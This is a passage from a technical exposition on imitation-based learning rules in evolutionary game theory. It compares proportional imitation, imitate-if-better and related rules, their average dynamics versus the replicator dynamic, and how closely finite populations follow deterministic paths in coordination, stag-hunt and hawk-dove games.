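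This depends on both the rule and the game. In the Moran process with the fitness values used above, the number of B players rises from one to two with probability 0.05 per step. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1 and realised outcomes, the probability is about 0.03. In hawk-dove, a lone hawk always earns 2 and no dove earns more than 1, so under imitate-if-better, any dove who draws the hawk as a role model copies it.

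### The case for proportional imitation

Schlag (1998), in *Why Imitate, and If So, How?*, asks which rule a person should choose if she knows almost nothing about her situation. She repeatedly picks one of several actions, each with random payoffs whose odds she doesn't know. She knows only the lowest and highest possible payoffs. After each round she sees what one other person did and earned, and she remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Any two people are equally likely to observe each other.

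She has no prior opinion about which actions are good, and must use the same rule in every situation. She also thinks only one round ahead, as if she had just taken over the place and the last action of a randomly chosen member of the population. Schlag requires that her rule never lower her expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the odds are and whatever the others are doing. This is equivalent to requiring that the average expected payoff never be expected to fall in a population where everyone uses the rule. Rules that meet the requirement are called *payoff-increasing* below. (Schlag also calls them "improving", but Urbano Arellano and Wang use that word for rules under which nobody copies a role model who did no better.)

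Imitate-if-better does not meet the requirement. Suppose one action always pays 4, and the other pays 10 with probability 0.45 and otherwise nothing, so the gamble pays 4.5 on average. Someone who takes the safe action and observes a gambler sees a better result, and switches, 45 per cent of the time. A gambler who observes someone taking the safe action switches 55 per cent of the time. The population therefore drifts towards the safe action, which is worse on average. Schlag (1996, working-paper version) shows that nearly everyone in a very large population following this rule eventually chooses the worse action.

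Proportional imitation corrects this by giving a win of 6 more weight than a win of 4. A person with the safe action now switches with probability 0.45 × 6/10 = 0.27, and a gambler switches with probability 0.55 × 4/10 = 0.22. The difference of 0.05 equals the gamble's advantage of 0.5 divided by the range of 10.

Schlag proves that every payoff-increasing rule must work in a similar way. It can only involve copying, because someone who switched to an action she had not observed might be switching to the worst one available. The restriction holds even if she and the person she observed have both just received the lowest possible payoff, since both may have been unlucky with a good action.

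Second, when two people with different actions observe each other, the one whose action has the higher expected payoff must not be more likely to switch. Suppose the gamble above paid 10 with probability 0.4, making it worth exactly 4, the same as the safe action. With slightly better odds, the safe action must not gain people on balance, and with slightly worse odds, the gamble must not. At exactly 0.4, switching must therefore be equally likely in both directions. Since the gamble wins by 6 in 40 per cent of cases and loses by 4 in 60 per cent, a difference of 6 must have one and a half times as much effect on switching as a difference of 4. The same argument applies to every other safe payoff and gamble, so the effect must always be proportional to the difference.

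Many rules meet this requirement, including never switching. Expected payoffs rise fastest under the rules that respond most strongly to payoff differences, which means dividing the difference by the full range of possible payoffs. Under one of several such rules, a learner ignores the role model's payoff and copies with a probability equal to the gap between her own payoff and the maximum, divided by the range. If payoffs run from 0 to 10 and she earned 4, she copies 60 per cent of the time. Proportional imitation is the only one of these best rules under which nobody copies a worse performer. It also involves the least switching and produces the least random variation in the population's average payoff.

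Schlag (1994) had already applied the argument to games, where the uncertainty comes from not knowing whom one will meet rather than from a slot machine's odds. The guarantee then assumes that the opponents do not change what they do. A population of imitators can still become worse off, since in hawk-dove the average payoff can fall as hawks spread.

Further support comes from competition between copying rules. Bjoernerstedt and Schlag find in *On the Evolution of Imitative Behavior* that evolution favours a class of payoff-increasing rules when people choose between two actions with unknown odds. If everyone used a rule that sometimes led the population to the worse action, a few people who always chose the better action would earn more, and their behaviour would spread.

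The result depends heavily on how little the learner knows. If she could see expected payoffs, imitate-if-better would be the best rule in Schlag's framework, because any action that looked better would be better. If she could observe two people instead of one, no rule would be best in every situation, though Schlag selects a modified form of proportional imitation in *Which one should I imitate?* (1996). The requirement is also demanding. Someone who knew that gambles like the one above were rare in her work might reasonably accept a rule that handled them badly. Imitate-if-better meets the requirement when luck adds the same kind of random variation to every action's payoff.

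### The case for imitate-if-better

Someone who can tell that a colleague did better, but not by how much, cannot use proportional imitation. Urbano Arellano and Wang ask which rules remain if copying can depend only on who did better. They require that the probability of copying stay the same however performance is rescaled, as long as its order is preserved. They also exclude rules under which people copy someone who did equally well or worse.

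Only imitate-if-better meets both conditions, up to a scaling factor. Rescaling can turn 1 and 2 into 1 and 1,000, or any other pair of unequal numbers, without changing which is larger. The probability of copying must therefore be the same whenever the role model did better. It need not be 1, and it may differ between kinds of situation. For example, someone might copy a more successful colleague half the time at work and a more successful friend every time in sport.

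People can follow such a rule without measuring performance in the same units or knowing the highest and lowest payoffs. Its drawback is that behaviour jumps at equality, because the smallest lead has the same effect as an enormous one.

A second argument concerns envy. Urbano Arellano and Wang suppose that people feel bad when a randomly observed peer has outdone them, but get no pleasure from outdoing others. This envy may depend on the size of the gap or only on being behind. Each person considers only the next comparison, and assumes that she will face the same kind of situation and that nobody else will have changed. If each option always performs the same in a given situation, then among rules that never copy an equal or worse performer, imitate-if-better is the only one that minimises total expected envy in every environment. Adopting a better option always reduces the expected envy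 from the next comparison, so there is no reason to copy it only some of the time.

The argument fails when luck affects performance. In Urbano Arellano and Wang's example, half the population uses an option that always yields 1, and the other half uses one that yields 0 or 2 with equal probability. People suffer a loss of 1 whenever the peer they observe did better. A user of the safe option suffers this loss only if she observes someone who got 2 from the risky one, which happens with probability 1/4. A user of the risky option gets 0 half the time, and then three quarters of her peers did better, so her expected loss is 3/8.

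The safe option therefore causes less envy, but imitate-if-better does not spread it. When users of different options observe each other, each has a 1/2 chance of seeing a better result, so the shares stay the same on average. Total envy would be lower if people copied a better performer only after earning 0 themselves. Users of the safe option would then never switch, while users of the risky option who earned 0 would switch to the safe one.

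Luck does not affect the ranking result, which concerns only the form a rule can take. But people who see only rankings cannot avoid the mistake in Schlag's gamble, because they cannot tell that 10 against 4 is a bigger win than 4 against 0.

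## The average motion of copying rules: when it is the replicator dynamic and when it is not

### Inflow minus outflow

In the earlier example, ten agents play the coordination game, split evenly, and follow imitate-if-better on realised outcomes. Each revision adds a B player with probability 0.123 and removes one with probability 0.069, so on average it adds 0.054 B players. One unit of time contains ten revisions, and each agent is a tenth of the population, so the expected growth of B's share is also 0.054 per unit of time. The same calculation for every population state gives a differential equation, called the *average motion* of the copying rule.

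Sandholm derives the equation for any number of strategies:

rate of change of xᵢ = inflow − outflow

The inflow to strategy i is the sum, over every other strategy j, of j's share times the chance that a user of j switches to i when she revises. The outflow is xᵢ times the chance that a user of i switches to another strategy.

Population size matters here only because nobody can meet or observe herself. In the example, B's expected growth is 0.054 with ten agents, 0.0624 with 1,000 and 0.0625 in the limit of an infinite population. The average motion uses this last value, and a large population stays close to the average motion for a limited time.

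*Mean Dynamics* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024) also includes experimentation. If a revising agent picks one of n strategies at random with probability μ, the copying part of the equation is multiplied by 1 − μ, and a new term, μ(1/n − xᵢ), pulls every share towards 1/n. States in which everyone plays the same strategy are then no longer rest points. With μ = 0.01, a population of proportional imitators that would otherwise go to all-A in the coordination game settles with about 1 per cent playing B.

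### From proportional imitation to the replicator dynamic

The derivation is easiest when agents compare expected payoffs. A user of strategy j draws a user of strategy i as her role model with probability xᵢ. If i has the higher expected payoff, she copies with probability (Fᵢ − Fⱼ)/Δ. The flow from j to i is therefore xⱼxᵢ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ)/Δ, and nobody moves the other way. If j has the higher payoff, the flow goes from i to j and equals xᵢxⱼ(Fⱼ − Fᵢ)/Δ. In both cases, i's net gain from j is

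xᵢxⱼ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ)/Δ

which is negative when i is behind. Adding up these gains over all the other strategies gives

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (Fᵢ − average payoff)/Δ

because the shares sum to one and each strategy's payoff counts according to its share. This is the replicator dynamic, slowed down by the factor Δ. In the coordination game Δ is 2, so B's share takes 6.7 units of time instead of 3.3 to rise from 0.5 to 0.99, or 6.7 revisions per agent on average.

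The same equation follows when agents compare realised outcomes, even though they then switch in both directions at once. Suppose a user of i earned u and a user of j earned v, and each is equally likely to be the learner with the other as role model. A learner who earned less than the role model switches with probability |u − v|/Δ, and one who earned more doesn't switch. The pair therefore contributes (u − v)/Δ to i's net gain, counting a loss as negative. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so the extra switches caused by luck cancel, and the average contribution over all possible outcomes is (Fᵢ − Fⱼ)/Δ, as before.

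When two strategies have the same expected payoff, the average motion is zero even if agents keep switching, so only chance can change their shares.

Fontanari proves the result for two strategies by following a single agent through one revision. The proof sorts the population into four groups, according to each agent's strategy and which of its two possible payoffs she received. There are ten ways for the agent to be using A afterwards:

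- She already used A, and someone else was the learner.
- She used A, was the learner, and drew another A player.
- She used A, drew a B player and kept A (four combinations of outcomes).
- She used B, drew an A player and switched (four combinations).

Fontanari adds the ten probabilities. Because nobody copies a worse performer, the sum contains two extra terms, both for pairs in which the A player earned more. In a large population, the chance that an agent uses A and earned a certain amount equals the share of such agents, so the two terms cancel and only the average difference in outcomes remains. The same argument works for games with more than two players, because it requires only a list of the possible payoffs.

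An earlier proof by Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert assumed that agents compare average payoffs and sometimes copy a worse performer. Fontanari's proof needs neither assumption, though Fontanari calls it elementary and not rigorous. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov, 2019) credits the result to a still earlier paper, Schlag (1998), for both expected payoffs and realised outcomes.

### Which other rules give the same equation

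*Mean Dynamics* derives the same average motion for two copying rules besides proportional imitation. Under one, the learner ignores her own payoff and copies with a probability equal to the gap between the role model's payoff and the lowest possible payoff, divided by Δ. Under the other, described earlier, only the gap between her own payoff and the maximum matters. For any pair of agents under either rule, the chance of a switch one way minus the chance of a switch the other way is still (u − v)/Δ.

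The average motion also depends on how many people a learner observes. Schlag's preferred rule for someone who observes two people has an average motion that is not the replicator dynamic. It belongs to a wider class that *Which one should I imitate?* calls aggregate monotone. In a single population, such a dynamic follows the same paths as the replicator dynamic, but the ratio of their speeds can vary along the way.

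The Fermi rule gives a different equation when agents compare realised outcomes, because its response to payoff differences is not proportional. With β = 1, a payoff lead of 1 makes the probability of switching towards the leader 0.46 higher than the probability of switching away. A lead of 2 raises this difference only to 0.76, whereas a proportional response would give 0.92, so large wins count for less than under proportional imitation. In the coordination game, this moves the threshold for B from 1/3 to about 0.347. The threshold approaches 1/3 again as β falls towards zero, because the response becomes nearly proportional.

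### When every win counts the same

Imitate-if-better takes this to its limit, since the size of a win does not count at all. When agents compare realised outcomes, the average motion is

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × sum over j of xⱼ × (probability that i's outcome beats j's − probability that j's outcome beats i's)

The probabilities refer to one randomly chosen user of each strategy. Loginov studies this equation for games with any number of strategies, following Izquierdo and Izquierdo's work on two-strategy games.

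In the coordination game, let x again be B's share. The conditions are the same as for ten agents, so a B player beats an A player with probability x and loses with probability (1 − x)². B's share therefore changes at the rate x(1 − x)(x − (1 − x)²), and the threshold, where x = (1 − x)², is about 0.382.

A population that starts with 35 per cent playing B lies between the two thresholds. The table shows how each possible pair of outcomes affects B at that starting share.

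| B player earned | A player earned | Probability | Effect on B, proportional imitation | Effect on B, imitate-if-better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2275 | +1/2 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1225 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4225 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0 | 0 |
| Average effect | | | +0.025 | −0.0725 |

B has the higher expected payoff, 0.70 against 0.65, but A wins more of the comparisons. Under proportional imitation, the population moves towards all-B and reaches 99 per cent B after about 13 units of time. Under imitate-if-better, it moves towards all-A and reaches 99 per cent A after about 8. Both populations play the same game, start from the same state and see the same kinds of results. The rules differ only when a B player who earned nothing sees an A player who earned 1, or an A player who earned 1 sees a B player who earned 2. In these cases, agents always copy under imitate-if-better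 but copy only half the time under proportional imitation.

Learning without copying can remove the threshold. *Mean Dynamics* includes a rule under which a revising agent tries each strategy once, against a new random opponent each time, and adopts whichever earned more. If both earned nothing, she picks one at random. B's share grows at the rate x(1 − x)/2, so B spreads from any starting population that contains both strategies. When B is rare, copiers have few successful B players to observe, but an agent who tests B herself doesn't need to find someone who already uses it.

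### Higher stakes and the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, stag hunters who find a partner earn more than any hare hunter, and those who don't earn less. If x is the share hunting stag, stag hunters therefore win a fraction x of their comparisons with hare hunters and lose the rest. The average motion under imitate-if-better is x(1 − x)(2x − 1), and the threshold is 1/2 instead of 3/4.

If 60 per cent of the population hunts stag, stag hunters earn only 2.4 on average against 3 for hare hunters, but they win 60 per cent of the comparisons. Stag hunting therefore spreads, and its expected payoff overtakes that of hare hunting. Eventually everyone hunts stag and earns 4. Proportional imitators would all have ended up hunting hare and earning 3, so in this case a rule that can favour the strategy with the lower expected payoff eventually makes everyone better off.

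The comparison reverses when the stag is worth 100. The replicator threshold falls to 0.03, because a 3 per cent chance of 100 is worth as much on average as a certain 3. The threshold under imitate-if-better stays at 1/2, because 100 beats 3 no more often than 4 does. If 40 per cent of the population hunts stag, stag hunters earn 40 on average, more than 13 times as much as hare hunters. But 60 per cent of stag hunters earn nothing, and they switch to hare when they compare themselves with a hare hunter. Eventually everyone hunts hare and earns 3, although each would earn 100 if everyone hunted stag.

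Loginov uses a stag hunt of this kind, with a top payoff of 10, to show that a strategy's share can fall while its expected payoff is above average. The replicator threshold in such games can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the size of the payoffs, while the threshold under imitate-if-better is always 1/2.

Loginov also works out the thresholds for every other two-strategy coordination game. If one strategy has the single highest payoff, its threshold under imitate-if-better is about 0.293, 0.382 or 0.5, depending on how the other payoffs rank, so it never needs more than half the population to spread. In games with any number of strategies, a strict equilibrium attracts every population in which more than about 71 per cent already play it. (Loginov's proposition gives the bound as 1 − 1/√2, or about 29 per cent, but the proof establishes 1/√2.) The replicator dynamic has no such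 bound. If a stag were worth only 3.01, nearly everyone would already have to hunt stag for stag hunting to spread.

If a game has only two different payoffs, every win is the same size, so imitate-if-better gives the replicator dynamic at a different speed. The two equations can also agree by coincidence. In one of Loginov's examples, a stag hunter earns 4 if she meets another stag hunter and 1 if she meets a hare hunter, while a hare hunter earns 3 if she meets a stag hunter and 2 if she meets another hare hunter. Large and small wins balance, so both rules have a threshold of 1/2.

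### Hawks, doves and lucky fights

A stable mixture under imitate-if-better, unlike one under the replicator dynamic, need not be a Nash equilibrium, because the flows between two strategies can balance even when their expected payoffs differ. In the hawk-dove game, the stable mixture can be far from the Nash equilibrium.

Suppose first that each hawk loses exactly 1 in every fight. A hawk that met a dove earned 2, more than any dove, while a hawk that met another hawk earned less than any dove. If h is the share of hawks, hawks win a fraction 1 − h of the comparisons and lose a fraction h. The average motion is h(1 − h)(1 − 2h), which is also the replicator dynamic for this game, and the population settles at half hawks.

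If the loss from injury rises from 4 to 20, a fight gives each hawk −9 on average. The replicator dynamic would then take the population to one tenth hawks. If each fighting hawk earns −9 every time, imitate-if-better still leads to half hawks, because −9 is lower than the doves' payoffs just as often as −1 was. At this mixture hawks earn −3.5 on average and doves earn 0.5, yet the shares stay constant.

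The outcome changes again if fights have a winner and a loser, as in the original story. Half of the hawks that meet another hawk win 2, and the other half are injured. Only a fraction h/2 of all hawks are injured, and the rest earn more than any dove, so hawks win a fraction 1 − h/2 of their comparisons with doves. This is more than half in any mixed population. The hawks' share grows at the rate h(1 − h)² until almost no doves are left. At an injury cost of 20, hawks in an all-hawk population earn −9 on average, but imitators in a mixed population see more uninjured hawks than injured ones.

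Proportional imitation gives the same average motion in all these versions as long as the average result of a fight is the same. Replacing a lottery with its average therefore does not change the replicator dynamic, but it can change where a population ends up if its agents imitate anyone better off.

### Comparing expected payoffs

Many of these differences disappear if agents compare expected payoffs. With two strategies, agents then switch only from the worse strategy to the better one, whose share grows at the rate x(1 − x), whatever the size of its advantage. The share moves in the same direction as under the replicator dynamic, so the thresholds are the same: 1/3 for B in the coordination game and 3/4 for stag.

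Imitate-if-better does not slow down near a threshold as the replicator dynamic does, because even the smallest payoff lead is enough to prompt copying. In the coordination game, B's share rises from 0.34 to 0.99 in 5.3 units of time, compared with 15.8 under proportional imitation. In hawk-dove, a population with 10 per cent hawks reaches the even mixture after 2.2 units, whereas under the replicator dynamic it keeps getting closer but never reaches it.

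With three or more strategies, the direction of change can differ as well. Under imitate-if-better, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to the share of the population that earns less, minus the share that earns more. Suppose half the population earns 0, 30 per cent earn 1 and 20 per cent earn 10. The average payoff is 2.3, so the strategy earning 1 shrinks under the replicator dynamic. Under imitate-if-better it grows, because half the population earns less and only a fifth earns more.

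### Copying the highest earner

A learner who can see who is doing best may copy only that person. Golman (2010), in *Why Learning Doesn’t Add Up*, uses a version in which the learner observes one random agent and copies her only if her strategy has the highest expected payoff in the whole population. If the best strategy has share x, it grows at the rate x(1 − x), and every other strategy, from the second best to the worst, shrinks at the same proportional rate x. With only two strategies, this rule is the same as imitate-if-better applied to expected payoffs.

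Copying the highest realised outcome would have very different effects. In a large population playing the coordination game, some B players will almost certainly have met each other and earned 2, even if only a tenth of the population plays B. Agents who copied the top result would therefore all switch to B. They would likewise all hunt stag or play hawk, however risky those strategies are for a typical user.

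Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics*, study people who differ in what they gain from each of two options, such as getting a flu shot or not. One person at a time reconsiders and adopts the option used by the highest earner in the population. A rare option can spread quickly because people don't have to meet the top earner by chance to copy them. If x is the share using option A, it grows at rate 1 − x when the top earner uses A and shrinks at rate x when the top earner uses B.

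This rule can lead people to copy someone whose circumstances are unlike their own. One of Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's examples has six types of people, and 35 per cent of the population starts with A. The top earner uses A and belongs to a type that does well with it. A quarter of the population belongs to another type, which would earn about 0.17 from B and −0.53 from A at that point, but its members who use B still switch to A when they reconsider.

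As A spreads in this example, its top user's payoff falls and B's top user's payoff rises until the two are equal, when A's share x is about 0.509. Above that share, the top earner uses B, so people switch back to B. A finite population can therefore fluctuate around this point forever. The rate of change of x jumps there from 1 − x to −x, so an ordinary differential equation, which gives each state a single rate, does not fit. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi use a *differential inclusion*, which allows a range of rates at such a state, here anything from −x to 1 − x. This range includes zero, so the population can stay where the two top payoffs are equal.

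They prove that every path of this average motion converges to an equilibrium, under conditions that include each option having the top earner when everyone uses it. They also prove that the fluctuations in the shares vanish as the population grows. In simulations of the six-type example with 40 to 320 agents, the gap between the highest and lowest shares late in the run was smaller in larger populations. The proof covers only two options, and they leave open whether the fluctuations also vanish with three or more.

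The equilibria in this model are points where the population as a whole stops moving. They need not be Nash equilibria, because some people may still be using an option that is worse for them.

### Mixing two rules

People in a real population may copy in different ways, or use different rules at different times. With two strategies, wherever two rules move the population in the same direction, a mixture of them does too. In the coordination game, a population that uses proportional imitation for some revisions and imitate-if-better for others, both based on realised outcomes, has a threshold between 1/3 and 0.382.

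Golman shows that, with more strategies, a mixture of the two rules can lead to an equilibrium that neither would reach alone. The proof uses a game with five actions whose payoffs depend on a large number N. Each row of the table shows what an action earns against each of the five.

| Action | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | N |
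| 2 | ln N | ln N | ln N − N | ln N − N | ln N |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 1/N | 0 |
| 4 | 1 − 1/N | 1 − 1/N | 1 − 1/N | 1 − 1/N + 1/N² | 1 − 1/N |
| 5 | −N² | −N² | −N² | −N² | −N² |

Action 5 has a very low payoff, and action 1 does well only against action 5. It is a strict equilibrium for everyone to play action 2, and the same is true of actions 3 and 4. Action 2 has a high payoff, but only if hardly anyone plays 3 or 4.

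Golman combines two copying rules, both based on expected payoffs. Under the first, individuals copy only the best strategy. Under the second, the chance of copying a role model is proportional to how far the role model's payoff exceeds the lowest payoff currently earned, which gives the replicator dynamic except for its speed. As N grows, almost every mixed starting point leads to all-2 under the first rule and to all-3 under the second. A population that uses each rule with some fixed probability goes to all-4 instead.

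What happens to actions 3 and 4 while action 5 is disappearing explains the result. Suppose N is 1,000 and each action starts with a fifth of the population. Action 1 then earns about 200, more than any other action.

If agents copy only the best, action 1 spreads and all the others shrink at the same rate. By the time there are too few users of action 5 to exploit, actions 3 and 4 have become just as rare. Action 2 is then safe to use and has the highest payoff, so it takes over.

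Action 5 earns −1,000,000 and pulls the average payoff down to about −200,000. The other four actions earn far more than this, so under the replicator dynamic they all grow at first. Actions 3 and 4 remain common, which makes action 2 a poor choice, and action 1 fades once there is nobody left to exploit. Action 4 gains on action 3 while action 1 is still around, because 4 earns almost 1 against it and 3 earns nothing. But once only 3 and 4 remain, 3 earns more as long as it has more than about one user for every 1,000 users of 4. It has far more than that, so it takes over.

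In the mixed population, actions 3 and 4 shrink, but more slowly than action 5, so enough agents still use them to keep action 2 unattractive. When action 5 has almost disappeared, nearly everyone is playing action 1, and action 4 has the highest payoff against that population. Agents who copy only the best then switch to action 4, and action 3 never becomes common enough to overtake it.

The result holds for any fixed mixture if N is large enough, even one in which agents use one of the rules 99.9 per cent of the time. But if N is fixed, a population that would reach all-3 under the replicator dynamic will still do so when agents copy only the best in a sufficiently small fraction of revisions.

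## Intermediate periods: how closely a finite population follows the deterministic path

### The approximation theorem

The average motion gives the expected direction of a finite population, but chance also affects where the population goes. In 1970, the mathematician Thomas Kurtz proved a general theorem about how far chance can move a random process from the path of its average motion. Game theorists later applied it to populations that learn. The version in Sandholm's survey holds for any fixed length of time and any margin of error. For example, if the population is large enough, its shares will stay within 0.05 of the deterministic path throughout 5 units of time, with a probability as close to one as desired.

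A large population stays close to the deterministic path because of the law of large numbers. In a population of 10,000, a hundredth of a unit of time contains 100 revisions, which can change a strategy's share by at most 0.01. The chances of a step up or down therefore stay almost the same, so the revisions are like repeated tosses of the same biased coin, and much of the luck cancels out. In a population of a million, the same interval contains 10,000 revisions, which can still change the share by at most 0.01, and far more of the luck cancels out.

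The theorem requires the chances of switching strategies to vary gradually with the population state. Sandholm (2002), in *Evolution and Equilibrium under Inexact Information*, considers this realistic because people rarely know exactly what others are doing or each strategy's payoff, so a tiny change in the population should not change their behaviour abruptly. Proportional imitation and imitate-if-better both meet the condition when agents compare realised outcomes.

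Imitate-if-better does not meet this condition when agents compare expected payoffs, because the direction of copying reverses abruptly at the threshold. A large population that starts exactly at the threshold could follow one path towards all-A or another towards all-B. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi face the same difficulty when agents copy the highest earner. They use a more general theorem, by Gregory Roth and Sandholm, which guarantees only that a large population stays close to one of the possible paths.

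In every version, the time span must be fixed before the population size is chosen. Given unlimited time, a population that experiments will reach every state, however far from the deterministic path. Even without experimentation, hawk-dove players who copy based on realised outcomes will eventually all use the same strategy, which puts the population 0.5 away from a path that stays at half hawks.

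### How large is large enough?

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, give an upper limit on the probability of a large error. Above some minimum population size N, the probability that any share strays from the deterministic path by ε or more before time T is at most

2m × e^(−cε²N), where c = e^(−2λT) / (8T(√2 + S)²)

For a single population, m is the number of strategies minus one. S is the greatest speed of the average motion, and λ is a constant such that the rates of change at two population states a distance d apart differ by at most λ × d. The limit also holds, with minor changes, if agents revise at random times instead of at regular intervals.

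The error probability falls exponentially as the population grows, but c becomes very small over long periods. In the coordination game under imitate-if-better with realised outcomes, λ is 1 and S is about 0.18. The table shows how many agents the formula requires for a 99 per cent chance of staying within 0.1 of the path.

| Units of time | Agents required by the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 |
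| 5 | 1.2 billion |
| 10 | 52 trillion |

These population sizes are far larger than is usually necessary. The formula must cover every starting point and assumes that errors grow at the rate λ for the entire period, although in this game they never grow much faster than half that rate. If half the population starts out playing B, 10,000 agents are plenty. The formula is mainly useful for theory, because the error probability falls exponentially with N, which lets Benaïm and Weibull prove results about much longer periods.

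### The size of the deviations

A closer estimate comes from adding a random term to the average motion. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, derive this *diffusion approximation* for two strategies. Let *up* and *down* be the probabilities that one revision raises or lowers the number using a strategy. Over a short time Δt, the change in the strategy's share is approximately

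(up − down) × Δt + √((up + down) × Δt / N) × Z

where Z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first part is the average motion. The second follows from counting revisions. Each one changes the number of users by 1, −1 or 0, with a variance of roughly up + down. There are N × Δt revisions, so the variance of the number of users is about (up + down) × N × Δt. Dividing by N² turns this into the variance of the share, and its square root is the standard deviation.

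For example, suppose half of a large population plays B in the coordination game and agents use imitate-if-better. Each revision adds a B player with probability 0.125 and removes one with probability 0.0625. Over 0.1 units of time, B's share should rise by about 0.006. With 100 agents, the standard deviation of the change is 0.014, so B's share could easily fall instead. With 10,000 agents, the standard deviation is 0.0014, so B's share almost certainly rises.

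The random term is zero when everyone uses the same strategy, so uniform populations remain absorbing. *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics* (Claussen, 2008) describes the two parts as successive levels of approximation, first a replicator-type equation and then a finite-size correction proportional to 1/√N.

Traulsen and colleagues tested the approximation by simulating a prisoner's dilemma. Defectors started at 10 per cent of the population, and the researchers measured the share of defectors when the replicator dynamic predicted 50 per cent. Across a million runs for each population size, the results agreed closely with the diffusion approximation. The variance between runs was proportional to 1/N, and so was the gap between the mean of the runs and the deterministic path. Making the population 100 times larger therefore divides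 the typical deviation of a single run by 10 and that of the mean of many runs by 100.

### Fluctuations in hawk-dove

Once a hawk-dove population reaches its stable mixture, agents who compare realised outcomes keep switching strategies. Equal numbers switch each way on average, so the mixture doesn't change on average, but in some periods more agents switch one way than the other.

Two opposing effects determine how far the hawks' share strays from one half under imitate-if-better. Chance adds 1/(4N) to the variance per unit of time. The average motion shrinks any small deviation at a rate of half its size, which reduces the variance V at a rate of V. The two effects balance when V is 1/(4N), so the standard deviation is 1/(2√N), the value given in *Analysis of these models*. For 100 agents it is 0.05, so the number of hawks is between 40 and 60 about 95 per cent of the time. The spread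 would be the same if each agent chose a strategy by tossing a fair coin.

The textbook chapter checks the formula with one simulation, in which the population grows from 20 agents to 200 and then to 2,000. The standard deviations in the three stages were 0.108, 0.044 and 0.012, compared with predictions of 0.112, 0.035 and 0.011.

The average motion alone does not determine these fluctuations. In this game, proportional imitation takes the population along the same average path as imitate-if-better, at a third of the speed. However, the standard deviation for 100 agents is larger under proportional imitation, at about 0.061, because the pull back towards the mixture is a third as strong while random switching per unit of time falls only by half. If agents compared expected payoffs instead, the fluctuations would disappear, because all copying would stop when 51 of the 100 agents were hawks.

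### One hundred agents in the coordination game

With only 100 agents, a computer can calculate the exact probability of every state after any number of revisions, without simulation. *Analysis of these models* does this for the coordination game under imitate-if-better with realised outcomes, starting from an evenly split population. After 500 revisions, or five per agent on average, most of the probability lies at high shares of B, and the chance that all 100 agents already play B is about 6.7 per cent. On the deterministic path, B's share is about 0.96 by then and never reaches 1.

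The chapter repeats the calculation for populations that start with 40 or 30 B players. Its formulas for the steps up and down also give the probability that B eventually takes over.

| Starting share of B | Deterministic path after 500 revisions | Chance that B eventually takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 99.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.024 | 1.7% |

The deterministic path predicts the winning standard well from starting points of 0.5 and 0.3. From 0.4, it leads to all-B, but more than a third of populations end up at all-A. The path's value of 0.63 after 500 revisions is not typical of the populations either, because by then some are nearly all B, others are nearly all A, and the rest are spread between them.

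A B share of 0.4 is close to the threshold, which is about 38.5 B players for 100 agents. With 40 B players, a revision adds one with probability 0.096 and removes one with probability 0.088. Over the next 25 revisions, the expected gain is only 0.2 of a B player, while the standard deviation is about 2. Chance can easily produce a net loss of two B players, which takes the population below the threshold, and the average motion then carries it towards all-A. With 50 B players, a revision is twice as likely to add a B player as to remove one, and the population would have to lose 12 to fall below the threshold.

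Near the threshold, the average motion also magnifies any deviation that luck produces. A small gap above or below the threshold doubles in about 1.3 units of time, so early luck matters far more than later luck. The overall effect is almost the same as shifting the starting share by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.041 and then following the deterministic path. A start at 0.4 is only 0.015 above the threshold, so the shift often puts the population below it. In hawk-dove, the average motion halves a small deviation every 1.4 units of time, so early luck soon stops mattering.

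Larger populations follow the path more closely, as the next table shows. The middle column gives the standard deviation of B's share when the deterministic path reaches 0.75, about 2.4 units of time after starting at 0.5. These values come from the diffusion approximation.

| Agents | Standard deviation, starting from 0.5 | Chance that B takes over, starting from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 64% |
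| 1,000 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | over 99.99% |

Even 10,000 agents can end up on the wrong side if they start close enough to the threshold. The range of starting shares from which either standard has a real chance of winning narrows in proportion to 1/√N, but it never vanishes in a finite population.

### Starting exactly at a threshold

On the deterministic path, a population that starts exactly at the threshold stays there forever. By the approximation theorem, for any period chosen in advance, a large enough population will also remain close to the threshold. Sandholm's 2002 paper points out that the theorem therefore helps little in judging which equilibria will last. Away from equilibrium, the expected motion outweighs the effects of chance on individual agents, but at an equilibrium the expected motion is zero and only chance moves the population.

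Sandholm multiplies each deviation from the equilibrium by √N so that it does not shrink to nothing as the population grows. At a stable mixture, as in hawk-dove, the scaled deviations quickly settle into a fixed distribution. At an unstable one, they keep spreading. In the coordination game under imitate-if-better, a population of 100 that starts at the threshold reaches a standard deviation of 0.1 after about 1.8 units of time. A population of 10,000 takes 6 units to spread as far, and a population of a million takes about 10. Making the population 100 times larger therefore delays the spread by only about four units of time.

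A finite population can also get past a point where the deterministic path stops. Zino, Como and Fagnani (2018) give an example with two options in *On stochastic imitation dynamics in large-scale networks*. If x is the share using the first option, that option's payoff exceeds the other's by (3 − 4x)(4x − 1)². This difference is positive whenever x is below 3/4, except at 1/4, where the options tie. A deterministic path that starts below 1/4 rises towards 1/4 and never passes it. In simulations with 2,500 and 25,000 agents, the population stayed near 1/4 for a while, until chance carried it past and the average motion took it to 3/4, where it still was when the simulations ended.

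### Long stays near a stable state

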